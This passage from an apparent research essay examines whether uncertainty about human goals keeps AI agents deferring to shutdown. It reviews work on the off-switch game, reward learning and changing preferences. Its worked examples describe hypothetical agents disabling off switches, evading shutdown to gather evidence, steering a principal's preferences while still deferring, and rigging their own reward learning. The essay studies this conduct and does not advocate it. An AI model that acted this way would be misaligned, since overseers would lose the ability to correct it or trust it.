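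Whether the principal should accept an agent that refuses correction depends on how likely its final beliefs are to be right, and she may reasonably disagree with the agent about that. In the example with two goals, ignoring what the agent loses by resisting, refusal is worth 1 if the agent has the right goal and 0 if it doesn't, while obedience is worth 0.7. She therefore benefits from an agent that refuses only if she is more than 70% sure that it has the right goal. After seven observations the agent is 96.7% sure, but that figure assumes that one of its two candidate goals is correct. If she thinks there is a 30% chance that neither is, she is only about 68% sure (0.7 × 0.967) that the agent has the right goal, and she should prefer one that obeys. If refusal with the wrong goal were worth −10 instead of 0, she would have to be more than 97% sure before she let the agent refuse.

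### How much a small error matters

In the exchange that Astral Codex Ten published, Russell also objected that the agent in MIRI's argument ends up certain of a very bad goal. He thought this could happen only if its designers had given zero probability to everything except paperclips in one of three colours. If the prior instead left out the true utility function but included one that was 0.1% different, people would still get at least 99.9% of the utility they would have had from the true one. Russell thought this was probably far more than they could achieve unaided.

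His conclusion follows if the error is small for every possible outcome. Let U\* be the true function and U′ the agent's, and suppose they never differ by more than δ. Let *x*\* be the best outcome by U\* and *x*′ the best by U′. Then:

U\*(*x*′) ≥ U′(*x*′) − δ ≥ U′(*x*\*) − δ ≥ U\*(*x*\*) − 2δ

People therefore lose at most 2δ. If the best outcome is worth 1, a δ of 0.0005 guarantees them 99.9% of it.

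An error that is small on average gives no such guarantee. An agent that maximises U′ looks for the outcome with the highest score, so it may well choose one that U′ badly overrates. If U′ is correct about 999 outcomes out of 1,000 but gives its highest score to the remaining one, which is worthless, the agent picks that one. Carey's two formulas, which differ by a single character, give the same result when θ is 0 but results 104 apart when θ is 1.

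Yudkowsky expects errors of this second kind. He told Russell that MIRI's concern applies to any rule for learning human values that anyone can now state. He predicted that by the time an agent using such a rule no longer thinks further evidence worth collecting, the average of the goals it still considers possible will be so far from human values that maximising it would destroy everything people care about. He granted that a correct rule might exist, but said that an agent using it would still not let people shut it down or add any line of code they had left out.

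Russell thought this understated the progress made by having a machine search for human values instead of writing them down. He compared that progress to proving a square-root algorithm correct rather than guessing the root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves. He objected that no one has such a rule, and said he could show how any clear proposal for one would prove fatal.

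He asserts this in the exchange without demonstrating it. Christiano's problem gives the claim some support, because no known rule solves it even when the designers have unlimited data and computing power. If Christiano is right, designers who make an agent uncertain must still solve the hard part of value learning, because they need a procedure that gives a good answer once the uncertainty is gone.

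A more modest defence is that agents may remain far from fully updated for a long time. If research into human error kept pace with AI, each generation of systems could act on the best current account of what people want, and their help might give researchers more time to develop better methods. This is compatible with Christiano's view of the problem, and he calls the value-learning approach a particularly promising angle on AI safety.

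### Whether evidence can correct a wrong model

Astral Codex Ten suggests that Yudkowsky's arguments make sense if an agent could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct, and that Russell's make sense if it couldn't.

A wrong model is easiest to correct when it predicts badly. The agent can check its forecasts against what people do, as policy mixing requires, and defer or look for new hypotheses when the forecasts fail. If it knows that its evidence is consistent with several goals, it can take that into account too. The error is uncorrectable when the model is wrong about what people want but right about what they will do. The agent then has no failed predictions to explain. It can even predict that its principal will try to switch it off, and attribute this to one of her known weaknesses.

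Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that models of this kind always exist for an agent that learns only from behaviour, but not that an agent with sensible assumptions about people would settle on one. The best evidence that workable assumptions exist is that people often agree about what someone else wants. But Armstrong and Mindermann also cite studies in which such judgements differed between Americans and Indians and between people of the same culture, and in which people's assessments of their own values changed with the order of the questions. Designers who copied human judgement would have to decide whose to copy, and which answers to use when one person's vary.

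More direct evidence would come from comparing an agent's inferences with something other than the behaviour it learned from. Researchers could test whether it predicts what people choose after long reflection, or what they do when a short cut to their goal opens up. They could also examine the preferences a system has inferred before letting it act on them. Steinhardt and Evans's experiment with Alice shows that two models can draw different conclusions from the same behaviour, but it can't show which is right, because they specified what she did and not how much she cared about the task. Any check on a real agent would have to happen while the agent still accepted correction, because an agent that is already sure of a wrong model has no reason to let anybody act on the result.

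## Keeping the agent uncertain for longer

If people can check an agent's conclusions only while it still accepts correction, designers have a reason to make that period last. They could try slowing the agent's learning, giving it a goal it can never fully learn, or changing how it makes decisions.

### Treating evidence as weaker than it is

In the worked example of eroding deference, each observation equalled the true value U plus noise with variance 4, and the agent stopped waiting for its principal at the fifth observation. Suppose designers program it to believe that the noise variance is 16. Each observation then adds 1/16 to the reciprocal of the agent's variance instead of 1/4, so the agent needs four observations to gain as much confidence as it used to gain from one. After *n* observations its standard deviation is 4/√(*n* + 4), which falls below the critical value of 0.88 at the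 seventeenth observation.

The delay grows in proportion to the false variance. With a believed variance of 64, deference ends at the 68th observation. Deference still ends for any finite believed variance, because the agent can become arbitrarily certain by observing for long enough.

The delay can leave the principal worse off. After sixteen observations, the agent thinks the action has a 13% chance of being harmful, while the evidence supports only 2%. Given the correct 2% probability, leaving the decision to the principal at that point loses 0.047 on average. That loss may be worthwhile if somebody uses the extra time to find a serious error in the agent's goal. The delay doesn't help if the agent never deferred in the first place, as with Carey's sign error.

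The agent also has to keep its false belief about the noise despite the evidence. Sixteen observations with a true variance of 4 typically show so little scatter that the chance of seeing that little would be about 0.2% if the variance were 16. An agent that could revise its estimate of the noise would soon do so, so designers would have to prevent it from making that revision.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated this remedy in their off-switch game. In the simulation, designers build an agent for customers they have never met. Market research gives them the correct distribution of U across customers, and each customer gives the agent a noisy estimate of her own U. The designers can make the agent believe that these estimates are noisier than they are. Doing so raised Δ, the incentive to defer. But the average payoff was highest when the agent's uncertainty matched the correct posterior,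 and fell as the uncertainty rose further.

Decision theory predicts a peak at the correct posterior, since false beliefs can't improve an agent's choices on average. The simulations also showed that the payoff fell more sharply when the agent had more actions to choose from. An invented example suggests why. An assistant can propose one of two hotels. Based on other customers, it expects the first to be worth 2 and the second 1, each with a variance of 4. This customer's remarks suggest values of 1 and 4, and the noise in them also has a variance of 4. Correct updating gives equal weight to the prior and the remarks, so the estimates become 1.5 and 2.5, and the assistant proposes the second hotel. If it instead believes the noise has a variance of 16, it gives the remarks a weight of only 20%. The estimates become 1.8 and 1.6, and it proposes the first hotel.

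The customer can refuse the first hotel, but she can't approve one that the assistant never mentioned. Even if she makes no mistakes, she is about 0.92 worse off on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

Designers could instead give the agent a false model of its principal. If the agent believed that she never errs, Δ could fall towards zero but not below it. Neth considers and rejects hard-wiring an agent to ignore the possibility of misleading replies. An agent needs an accurate model of human psychology for many tasks, such as playing the negotiation game Diplomacy, and one that assumed nobody ever misleads would be too limited for critical work. Neth adds that making an agent's model of people deliberately inaccurate is a poor way to secure deference, because inaccurate models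 can themselves cause failures to defer.

### Making the goal impossible to learn

As the believed variance rises without limit, the agent stops learning, so its doubts never shrink. Yudkowsky objects that this does not make its deference safe, because the agent accepts shutdown only because people's behaviour tracks the right goal, and behaviour that tracks the goal is also evidence of it.

Suppose instead that people would bring about the same outcome *v* whichever goal is right, so that watching them reveals nothing. Shutting down is then worth Σ P(Uᵢ)Uᵢ(*v*) to the agent. If the agent can produce *v* itself, staying on is worth at least as much, so it gains nothing by shutting down. Yudkowsky expected that it could probably do better than *v*, because if people can produce an outcome that is fairly good under every remaining goal, a more capable agent can probably produce a better one.

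The last possibility is a doubt that has nothing to do with human behaviour and that no evidence will settle. People's decisions then tell the agent nothing, and it marginalises. If the probabilities P(Uᵢ) can never change, then for any plan the agent might follow:

Σ P(Uᵢ) E[Uᵢ | plan] = E[ Σ P(Uᵢ)Uᵢ | plan ]

The left side is the value of the plan to an agent that is unsure of its goal, and the right side is its value to an agent whose one fixed goal is the weighted sum of the candidate goals. The two agents rank all plans the same way, so they also treat the off switch the same way.

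Suppose the coffee robot is 75% sure its principal wants coffee and can never find out whether she does. It then behaves like a robot with a fixed goal that values coffee at 7.5 and tea at 2.5. If there is a 10% chance that she will switch it off before it reaches the kitchen, leaving the switch alone is worth 6.75 and disabling it is worth 7.5. The robot therefore disables the switch, even though it is still as uncertain about what she wants as it was at the start.

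Making the goal hard but not impossible to learn can keep the agent accepting shutdown for a while. In the earlier example with two possible goals, the agent did best by evading shutdown and making seven observations, each correct 80% of the time. If people are harder to read and observations are correct only 60% of the time, evasion is never worth more than about 0.54, however many observations the agent makes. Shutting down is worth 0.7, so the agent accepts it.

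This protection depends on how much each observation reduces the agent's payoff. If the reduction is 0.001 instead of 0.01, the agent can make 75 observations, choose the right goal 96% of the time, and expect a payoff of 0.79. It then resists correction. Weak evidence would do little to make an agent more cautious if it could easily collect data or reread what people have already written.

### Leaving the goal permanently vague

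More evidence would not settle a question that the principal herself has no definite answer to. *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* (Armstrong, 2019) proposed a way for an agent to act on badly specified goals. Armstrong was concerned with Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once somebody optimises it.

In Armstrong's example, a robot crosses a grid to reach a flag and loses a point for every move. Its designers add a large penalty for running over a baby, and the robot avoids the baby but crushes some vases, which people also valued. Armstrong proposes that the robot treat the baby as one example of the things people value. Suppose the robot learns that people value about one object in six, and that it loses 10 points for crushing a valued object. A nine-move route over two unknown objects then has an expected score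 of −9 − 10 × (2/6), or about −12.3.

The robot can also correct for its designers' overconfidence. They first estimate that they value one object in twelve, then revise this to one in nine and finally to one in six, but they turn out to value one in three. The robot has seen them underestimate repeatedly, so it uses an estimate of one in three. It now crosses only one unknown object, because at that rate avoiding the second is worth a detour of up to three moves.

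This extra caution reflects a real pattern in the evidence, unlike an inflated noise variance. But it corrects only a quantity that the robot's model already contains. In the comments, Wei Dai asked how an agent would discover the error if its designers had assigned zero value, with complete certainty, to something terrible. Armstrong replied that this part of the proposal was underdeveloped.

Wei Dai also suspected that the proposal would fail in the same way as earlier attempts to get corrigibility from uncertainty. In a follow-up post, *Uncertainty versus fuzziness versus extrapolation desiderata*, Armstrong answered that he meant "fuzziness", which further knowledge does not resolve. He imagines someone who has never thought about population ethics, or how to compare populations of different sizes. In a hundred simulations, researchers introduce her to the subject in slightly different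 ways. She ends up favouring the largest total welfare in 45 runs, the highest average welfare in 15, and a compromise in 40.

Nothing is left to learn about her potential opinions, but the designers still have to decide what counts as her view. They could choose the most common answer, add the three theories together with weights of 45, 15 and 40, or weight them equally. They could also use a smooth minimum, which favours outcomes that none of the theories rates very badly. An agent with such a mixture behaves much like an uncertain one, and no discovery will ever narrow its goal.

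Wei Dai objected that an agent with a permanently vague goal could waste astronomical resources on values that people might have had but don't. It would also have no reason to help people make up their minds, and might obstruct them, because once they had settled on definite values they would want to shut it down or change its goal. He concluded that most of such an agent's safety would come from a separate solution to corrigibility.

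The two-goal example supports his point. Suppose the agent's goal is permanently half paperclips and half staples, which is a fixed goal even though it may look vague from outside. If people settle on paperclips and switch the agent off, they achieve 0.7 for paperclips and nothing for staples, which the agent values at 0.35. If it stays on and splits its resources, it achieves 0.5. It therefore has a reason to keep people from switching it off, and would prefer that they never made up their minds.

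Armstrong described fuzziness as closer to a design for low-impact agents, and did not offer it as a way of making agents corrigible. He saw the waste as a known loss that people might accept to avoid the likely failure of maximising the wrong goal. He thought this more reasonable if human values have diminishing returns to resources. If half the resources yield about 0.71 of the full value instead of 0.5, people who wanted only paperclips would lose 0.29 of that value to the agent's fuzziness instead of 0.5. Fuzziness can therefore limit the harm done by an agent that nobody can correct, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to accept correction.

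### Acting on the worst case

An agent could also keep its beliefs accurate but act on them more cautiously. Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter described such an agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). It keeps a set of plausible models of the world and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across them. A parameter controls how many models it considers. At each step it may hand control to a mentor, possibly a human. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least about as well as the mentor, while the probability that it defers falls to zero.

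Greater pessimism may only delay this, as a simplified version of the rule shows. In the two-goal example, suppose an agent discards any goal whose probability falls below some threshold and judges each option by its lowest value under the remaining goals. While both goals remain, shutting down has the highest such value, 0.7, so the agent accepts shutdown.

An observation that is right 80% of the time multiplies the odds of the goal it points to by four. With a threshold of 1%, the agent discards a goal once the other leads by four observations, which takes about seven observations in total. With a threshold of one in a million, it waits for a lead of ten, which takes about seventeen. Making the threshold ten thousand times lower therefore keeps the agent deferring for only about ten more observations.

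An agent that is pessimistic about the goal may not defer even at the start, because it can also judge the plan of evading shutdown and learning by its worst case. That plan was worth about 0.80 whichever of the two goals was right, so its worst case is also 0.80. To accept shutdown, the agent would need to take seriously a model in which people know what they want but the agent consistently misreads them. If each observation had only a 20% chance of being right, the agent would have a 3.3% chance of choosing correctly after seven observations, and the plan would be worth about −0.14.

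No number of such observations could rule that model out, because an agent that reads people correctly when they want paperclips will see signs of paperclips 80% of the time, and so will an agent that misreads them when they want staples. A pessimistic agent that kept both models would go on accepting shutdown. It would also never act on what it had learned from these observations, which is a serious drawback unless it can do useful work under supervision.

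### What a point estimate does to deference

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, let the agent learn before it decides whether to defer. The principal first sends it a list of her choices between pairs of options, and the agent uses these to estimate her utility function. It then carries out a new option, keeps the existing one, or leaves the decision to her. Her choices are noisy, so she may pick the wrong option when two are close in value.

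They proved that the main results of the original off-switch game hold in this setting. They also considered messages that lower the payoff when sent. In that case, an agent with no uncertainty never defers, even to a principal who makes no mistakes, because her answer would lower the payoff without giving the agent any new information.

In 1,000 simulated games, the agent received 30 noisy choices and estimated the principal's utility function in one of four ways. When it kept only its best estimate, it never deferred. The other three methods used different approximations to keep some measure of uncertainty, and they led to similar decisions, including deferring. Benavoli and colleagues concluded that designers should avoid models that give only point predictions, such as standard neural networks.

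An agent could thus stop deferring without learning much, because its design discards the doubt that remains. Keeping track of that doubt fixes this fault but doesn't make the doubt last. The simulations don't test whether it would last, because each agent received one batch of choices and decided once. Benavoli and colleagues left for later work both repeated games and whether designers could choose priors that favour deference.

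### Letting the principal decline to choose

Some of what an agent takes for the principal's mistakes may result from how it asks about her preferences. In a second paper, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) suppose that the principal judges options by two standards and has no fixed way of trading one against the other. When each of two options is better by a different standard, they are incomparable for her, meaning that she neither prefers one nor regards them as equally good. Her preferences are therefore incomplete.

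If the agent makes her choose anyway, she has to weigh the two standards on the spot, and the weights may differ each time, so she will sometimes reverse her choice. Benavoli and colleagues proved that under this model a fully rational person looks to the agent like one who makes random errors, and she seems to err most where the two standards conflict. An agent that is certain of her utility function will then never defer to her.

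Suppose one hotel scores 8 for price and 3 for location, and another scores 3 for price and 8 for location. On average, the principal weights price at 0.6 and location at 0.4, which makes the hotels worth 6 and 5. But her weight on price varies with a standard deviation of 0.1, and she picks the second hotel whenever it drops below 0.5, which happens about 16% of the time. An agent that knows these figures and values the hotels at her average weights expects 6 from booking the first hotel and 5.84 from asking her. It books without asking to protect her from choosing the second hotel by mistake, though she may have good reason to choose it.

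The remedy is to let her say she can't compare the two. The agent then keeps the two standards separate and ranks one option above another only if it is no worse by either standard. Under this rule, acting alone never beats deferring to a rational principal. Benavoli and colleagues also expect an agent to defer more often when it has to estimate two standards instead of one, because it will be less certain of them.

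An agent defers for longer when it thinks its principal is more reliable, so removing these apparent errors could extend deference considerably. But the result is weaker than the one for a single utility function, where deferring to a rational principal was strictly best for an uncertain agent. Here, deferring to such a principal is never worse but may be no better, so the agent may have no reason to ask. If the principal does make mistakes and the agent has no doubt about her standards, deferring is still worse. The agent can also become less useful, because it has no basis for acting when its options are incomparable.

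In this proposal, the principal has incomplete preferences. The philosopher Elliott Thornley instead proposes giving the agent incomplete preferences about shutdown. His proposal has a different purpose, since it does not rely on the agent having anything to learn.

### Cautious agents that avoid learning

Changing how an agent makes decisions can undermine the argument for deference. Neth argues that an agent may turn down free information if it gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, as the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory allows. An invented example shows how this can happen.

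An agent has a routine worth 0 and could switch to an alternative that is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1. The principal will tell it which if asked, and she is right 80% of the time. Asking her does not reduce the agent's payoff. The agent scores a gamble by starting with the value of the worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, multiplied by the square of the probability of doing at least that well. Switching without advice scores −1 + 0.5² × 2 = −0.5, so the agent would keep to its routine.

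If she recommended the alternative, it would have an 80% chance of being good and would score −1 + 0.8² × 2 = 0.28, so the agent would switch. Before it hears from her, listening gives it a 10% chance of getting −1, a 50% chance of 0 and a 40% chance of 1. Listening therefore scores −1 + 0.9² + 0.4² = −0.03, which is less than the 0 it gets by not listening. An agent that maximised expected utility would value the same advice at 0.3.

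Neth finds a similar problem with agents that hold a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Designers might want such agents when data are scarce, but an agent that dislikes ambiguity may also avoid information. Neth grants that it is reasonable to say designers shouldn't build agents of either kind, but notes that many people are sensitive to risk and ambiguity themselves and may want AI systems to share their attitude.

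These examples show that designers can't assume that a more cautious agent will still choose to hear from its principal, although they don't show that every cautious agent refuses information. Neth describes a wider dilemma in proving that AI agents will defer. Strong assumptions, such as exact updating and perfect access to people's preferences, allow strong proofs, but real agents may not satisfy them. Weaker assumptions cover more agents but support much weaker conclusions.

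If the principal's replies may be misleading, the result also depends on the agent's prior. Advocates of the off-switch game had hoped that designers would not need to specify the right reward function, because the agent would defer if the designers got it wrong. Neth argues that specifying the right prior is presumably just as hard.

### What the principal's decision has to add

An agent may be able to consult some other source and then decide without its principal. Let L be the expected value of deciding after it has consulted that source, and let *c* be what it loses by doing so, including any loss from evading the principal. The agent has reason to wait only if:

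E[π(U)U] ≥ max(E[U], 0, L − *c*)

The agent will therefore keep deferring only if the principal's decisions keep giving it new information that it can't get more easily elsewhere, and enough of it to outweigh her mistakes. Facts the agent has already learned don't count, because it can use them without asking her.

The principal's circumstances, or changes in what she wants, could keep the agent uncertain. Suppose the agent in the worked example books trips for her. Each trip's value is the sum of a lasting part, which the agent gradually learns, and a part that depends on plans she hasn't mentioned. The second part has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and takes a new value for each trip. As before, the agent's estimate of the lasting part stays at 1 and the principal errs 5% of the time.

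However much the agent learns about her lasting taste, the standard deviation of its estimate of the next trip's value never falls below 1. Δ settles at 0.025 instead of −0.05, and the agent keeps asking indefinitely. If the new part has a standard deviation of only 0.5, the agent stops asking at the seventh observation. With this error rate, it keeps asking only if the lasting value of a trip is less than about 1.14 times the standard deviation of the new part. So it would stop asking about trips she nearly always enjoys and keep asking about those where her plans often matter.

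The new information must also be hard to get without her. If an agent could learn a trip's full value by reading her calendar, it would expect 1.083 from reading it and deciding alone, compared with 1.025 from asking her. It would stop asking if reading the calendar reduced the 1.083 by less than about 0.06.

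## Modelling preferences as changing over time or between contexts

The agent that booked trips kept asking its principal because each trip depended partly on new plans she hadn't mentioned. Tastes usually change more gradually. Someone who loved crowded cities last year may like them a little less this year, and less again the year after. The agent's evidence is then always slightly out of date. The principal knows what she wants now, so her decisions keep giving the agent new information.

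### How fast preferences must drift

An invented example shows how much change this takes. As in the earlier example of eroding deference, the agent's estimate of U stays at 1, the principal errs 5% of the time, and the agent waits for her only while the standard deviation of its belief is above about 0.88. Now the agent observes U once after each decision, with noise of variance *r*. U then changes by a random amount, with mean 0 and variance *q*, before the next decision.

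Let M be the variance of the agent's belief just before a decision. The observation reduces it to M*r*/(M + *r*), and the drift adds *q*. M therefore settles where:

M = M*r*/(M + *r*) + *q*, or M² − *q*M − *qr* = 0

Without drift, M falls towards zero as before. If *r* is 4, as in the earlier example, the standard deviation stays above 0.88 only if *q* is more than about 0.12, meaning that U changes between decisions with a standard deviation of about 0.35. The next table shows where the agent's uncertainty settles, and the resulting incentive to defer, for three rates of drift and two qualities of observation.

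| Drift *q* | Standard deviation, *r* = 4 | Δ, *r* = 4 | Standard deviation, *r* = 0.25 | Δ, *r* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.69 | −0.030 | 0.37 | −0.050 |
| 0.25 | 1.06 | 0.039 | 0.64 | −0.036 |
| 1 | 1.60 | 0.183 | 1.10 | 0.047 |

A noise variance of 0.25 could describe a more perceptive agent, or one that makes sixteen of the original agent's observations between decisions. When the drift *q* is 0.25, the original agent keeps asking indefinitely and the better observer stops, although the principal's preferences change equally fast in both cases. The better observer would keep asking only if *q* exceeded about 0.58. To keep an agent asking, preferences therefore have to change faster than it can follow them.

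Better observation cannot remove the agent's uncertainty about the latest change, because that change always comes after the last observation. M can therefore never be less than *q*, and an agent whose principal drifts by more than about 0.77 per step keeps asking however well it observes. It would stop only if it could learn about the latest change from a source other than her, as the booking agent could by reading her calendar.

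Holding the estimate at 1 is a more serious simplification here than it was before. If U wandered at random with a *q* of 0.25, its standard deviation after 400 decisions would be about 10, and the agent would usually be sure whether the action was good or bad. It would ask only when its estimate was within about 1.2 of zero, roughly one time in ten. Drift sustains deference better if tastes keep returning to a level where the decision is close.

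Changing preferences can also remove an agent's reason to evade shutdown in order to learn. In the example with two possible goals, the agent expected about 0.80 from evading shutdown, making seven observations and then acting, compared with 0.7 from shutting down. Shutting down would be better if the agent thought there was more than about a 10% chance that people would switch to the other goal after its last observation. This assumes that the agent can't observe people again before it acts, and that people working alone would follow their own change of mind. An agent that could keep observing them while it worked could also follow the change, and would again have a reason to resist shutdown.

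### Preferences the agent can change

Nothing the agent does in the drift example affects what its principal wants. Real people's tastes respond to what they see and hear, including what their AI systems show them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a model of this. It extends the Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step choice in which the current state and the agent's action determine the chances of each next state. Carroll and colleagues add a parameter θ for the person's "cognitive state", which covers anything that affects how she evaluates what happens, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the rule for what happens next becomes:

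T(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*)

When a person is in cognitive state θ, taking action *a* in state *s* has some probability of leading to state *s*′ and cognitive state θ′. An action can therefore change the standard by which she judges later actions.

In their main example, an AI system can either show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or do nothing. Bob dislikes them, so the first showing gives a reward of −100. But it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later showing gives 100. A system that plans at least three steps ahead and maximises the sum of Bob's reactions as they occur does better by converting him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time have much the same objective.

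They count a policy as influencing someone if it makes her reward function evolve differently than it would have if the system had done nothing. They also prove a more general result for cases where the agent can cause a permanent switch from one reward function to another. If the switch allows a higher average reward than the agent could earn without it, every optimal policy causes the switch once the agent plans far enough ahead.

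Shortening the agent's planning horizon removes some kinds of influence but can encourage others. A system that plans only one step ahead may show clickbait, which earns a click now but leaves the user disillusioned later. A system with a longer horizon would account for that disillusionment.

An agent can also steer its principal's preferences while still deferring to her. For example, the agent whose belief about U has mean 1 and standard deviation 2 might first persuade her to like the proposed action more, raising U by 1 whatever it was before. If her tastes at the time of the action are what count, this raises the value of waiting for a principal who makes no mistakes from 1.40 to 2.17. The chance that she approves also rises, from 69% to 84%. The agent still leaves the decision to her, so counting how often it asks would not reveal the steering.

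### Whose preferences count

Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her become healthier and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. If the assistant serves her earlier preferences, it should refuse the correction. If it serves her current ones, it should obey, but it may also have a reason to soothe her worries about her health, because that would make her easier to satisfy.

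The original assistance game keeps θ fixed, so this question doesn't arise. In the AXRP interview, Hadfield-Menell offered two ways to understand that assumption. θ might stand for something like a person's lasting welfare, which could well stay the same, but then its connection to her behaviour may be very complicated and she may not know it herself. Or θ might stand for how she feels from day to day, in which case her behaviour is a better guide to it, but the assumption that it stays fixed is wrong. An agent could in principle finish learning θ in the first sense, but in the second sense it would have more to learn as θ changed.

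Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that designers might give an agent whose principal can change:

| Objective | What scores the agent's actions | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Her reward function at each step | Often rewards changing her |
| Final reward | Her reward function at the end | Ignores any objections she had before the agent changed her |
| Initial reward | Her reward function at the start | Can lock in her early preferences |
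| Natural shifts | The reward functions she would have had if the agent did nothing | Gives up on helping her improve them, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time | Her reward function at each step, but the agent may not alter how it evolves | Often allows little except inaction |
| Myopic | Her current reward function, one step ahead | Makes the agent less capable and still allows quick influence |
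| Privileged reward | One reward function that designers judge correct | Leaves designers to choose, and can still reward influence |
| ParetoUD | Every reward function she could come to have | Often allows nothing except inaction |

Scoring by her initial preferences can still give the agent a motive to change her, even though it gains nothing from her later approval. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life once he had it. An agent that keeps to his initial preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he now rates every step at −10.

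ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose, requires "unambiguous desirability", meaning that the agent may follow a policy only if it scores at least as high as inaction under every reward function the person could come to have. Among the policies that meet this requirement, the agent picks one that can't be improved under one of those reward functions without getting worse under another. In Bob's case, only inaction meets the requirement. The requirement gives every possible later self something like a veto, but the agent applies it on the person's behalf.

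The comparison assumes that the agent already knows all of these reward functions and how its actions would change them, so it is fully updated in a very strong sense. It still has no obviously correct objective, because the person's different selves disagree. This disagreement doesn't give the agent a reason to defer to her, because no answer from her would resolve it. The agent instead follows whichever objective its designers chose. Armstrong's fuzzy goals had the same limitation.

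### Learning that an agent can rig

Even if the principal's real preferences stay fixed, an agent can have a motive to manipulate how it learns them. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their reward function while trying to maximise it. For example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and will adopt whichever goal the parent names. Banking yields a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it can choose its own goal by choosing whom to ask, and the higher reward gives it a motive to ask its mother.

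Armstrong and colleagues call such a process riggable, because the agent can push what it expects to learn towards a goal that is easier to satisfy. An uninfluenceable process has the form:

P(R | *h*) = Σ P(R | μ)P(μ | *h*)

Here R is a possible reward function, *h* is everything the agent has done and observed, and the sum runs over the possible environments μ. The environment determines which reward function is right, and the agent's experience is only evidence about which environment it is in. The child's process would meet this condition if the parents always agreed, because asking either one would then reveal the same fact.

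Unriggability, an intermediate condition, requires only that the agent's choices can't change the average of the reward functions it expects to learn. This still allows some manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent starts with the goal of winning. Before the toss, it can change its goal to losing, whichever side it gets. White's victory and black's victory each remain its goal with a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent makes the change because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

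Simulations with the banker and doctor example produced two odd kinds of behaviour in riggable agents. The agent moved around a small grid, where each step reduced its reward by 0.1. In one case, it already knew that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", but it still made a detour to ask the mother, and earned 9.5 instead of 9.9.

When the agent knew that both parents would say "doctor", it avoided asking them. Its learning process gave each goal a probability of one half until it heard an answer, so it went for the banker's money and expected a reward of 4.9. Measured by the doctor goal, which both parents would have named, it earned −0.1. It would have earned 0.9 by going straight for the doctor's stethoscope.

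The second agent is an extreme case of avoiding correction. It can predict what its principals would tell it, but the prediction doesn't count as learning, so it does better by not hearing them. Armstrong and colleagues also show that riggable agents can make choices that are certain to be worse under every goal they might learn. If asking the mother reduced the child's reward by 1 under either goal, the child would still ask her, because it would earn 9 that way and only 1 by asking the father.

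Their remedy is to define the goal by what would have happened without the agent. An agent told to maximise whatever reward function somebody writes in an envelope an hour from now can write one itself. If it is instead told to maximise the reward function that would have been in the envelope had nobody switched it on, it gains nothing by writing its own.

Letting people revise an agent's goal keeps their decisions relevant, but it also gives the agent a motive to manipulate them. Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, and that an uninfluenceable one requires designers to settle a great deal in advance. Defining the goal as a fact about the world removes the motive to manipulate, but the agent may then be able to finish learning the goal and no longer need people's decisions.

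Designers could try to get both by having the agent serve what its principal would want at each moment if the agent had never existed. Those preferences could keep drifting, and the agent could not influence them. But the real principal presses the switch, and the agent may have changed her. The agent would count any decision that differs from her counterfactual self's as a mistake. In the drift example with a *q* of 0.25 and an *r* of 4, it would stop asking once her error rate rose from 5% to more than about 8%.

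### When the principal is still learning what she wants

A person's choices may also change because she is finding out what she likes. In the AXRP interview, Hadfield-Menell imagines someone from a society without tea or coffee. The first drink she picks is weak evidence of which she will prefer, and a robot that assumed it was her favourite could keep serving her the wrong one.

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models such a principal. In a multi-armed bandit problem, someone chooses repeatedly among options with unknown average rewards, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines. In the paper's version, the human picks an option and the robot carries out either that choice or a different one. The human then sees the reward, but the robot sees only her next choice.

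The robot can do lasting harm if it assumes that its principal already knows her preferences. Suppose it always carries out the option she has picked most often. If the better option happens to give poor results at first, she may settle on the worse one, and the robot will then keep choosing it too. Chan and colleagues prove that this can continue forever. A robot that occasionally makes her try each option avoids this problem, as long as she most often picks the one with the best average result so far.

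They also simulated people who followed one of five learning strategies in a game with four options and 50 rounds. One strategy was to pick the option with the best record 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. A robot with the correct model of this strategy raised the total reward by about 2.1, while a robot that assumed the person already knew her preferences and made occasional slips lowered it by about 4.0. A separate test compared the estimates each model produced from a person's first five choices. For three of the five strategies, the model that left out learning produced a worse estimate than having no evidence. A robot using that model may stop asking much too early, because it is confident about preferences that its principal hasn't formed yet.

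Even with the correct model, the robot eventually stops deferring. In one version of the game, the robot starts each round by either choosing an option itself or letting the human choose. The trained robots first tried the options themselves so that she could see the results, then let her choose while they watched, and finally chose what they took to be the best option. Her learning postpones the robot's period of deference but doesn't extend it indefinitely, because the average rewards never change and she eventually has little left to discover.

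This pattern comes from how trained robots behaved with simulated humans. Chan and colleagues do not report how often the robots deferred. Neither Carroll and colleagues nor Armstrong and colleagues measure deference directly.

### Trusting an instruction only where it was written

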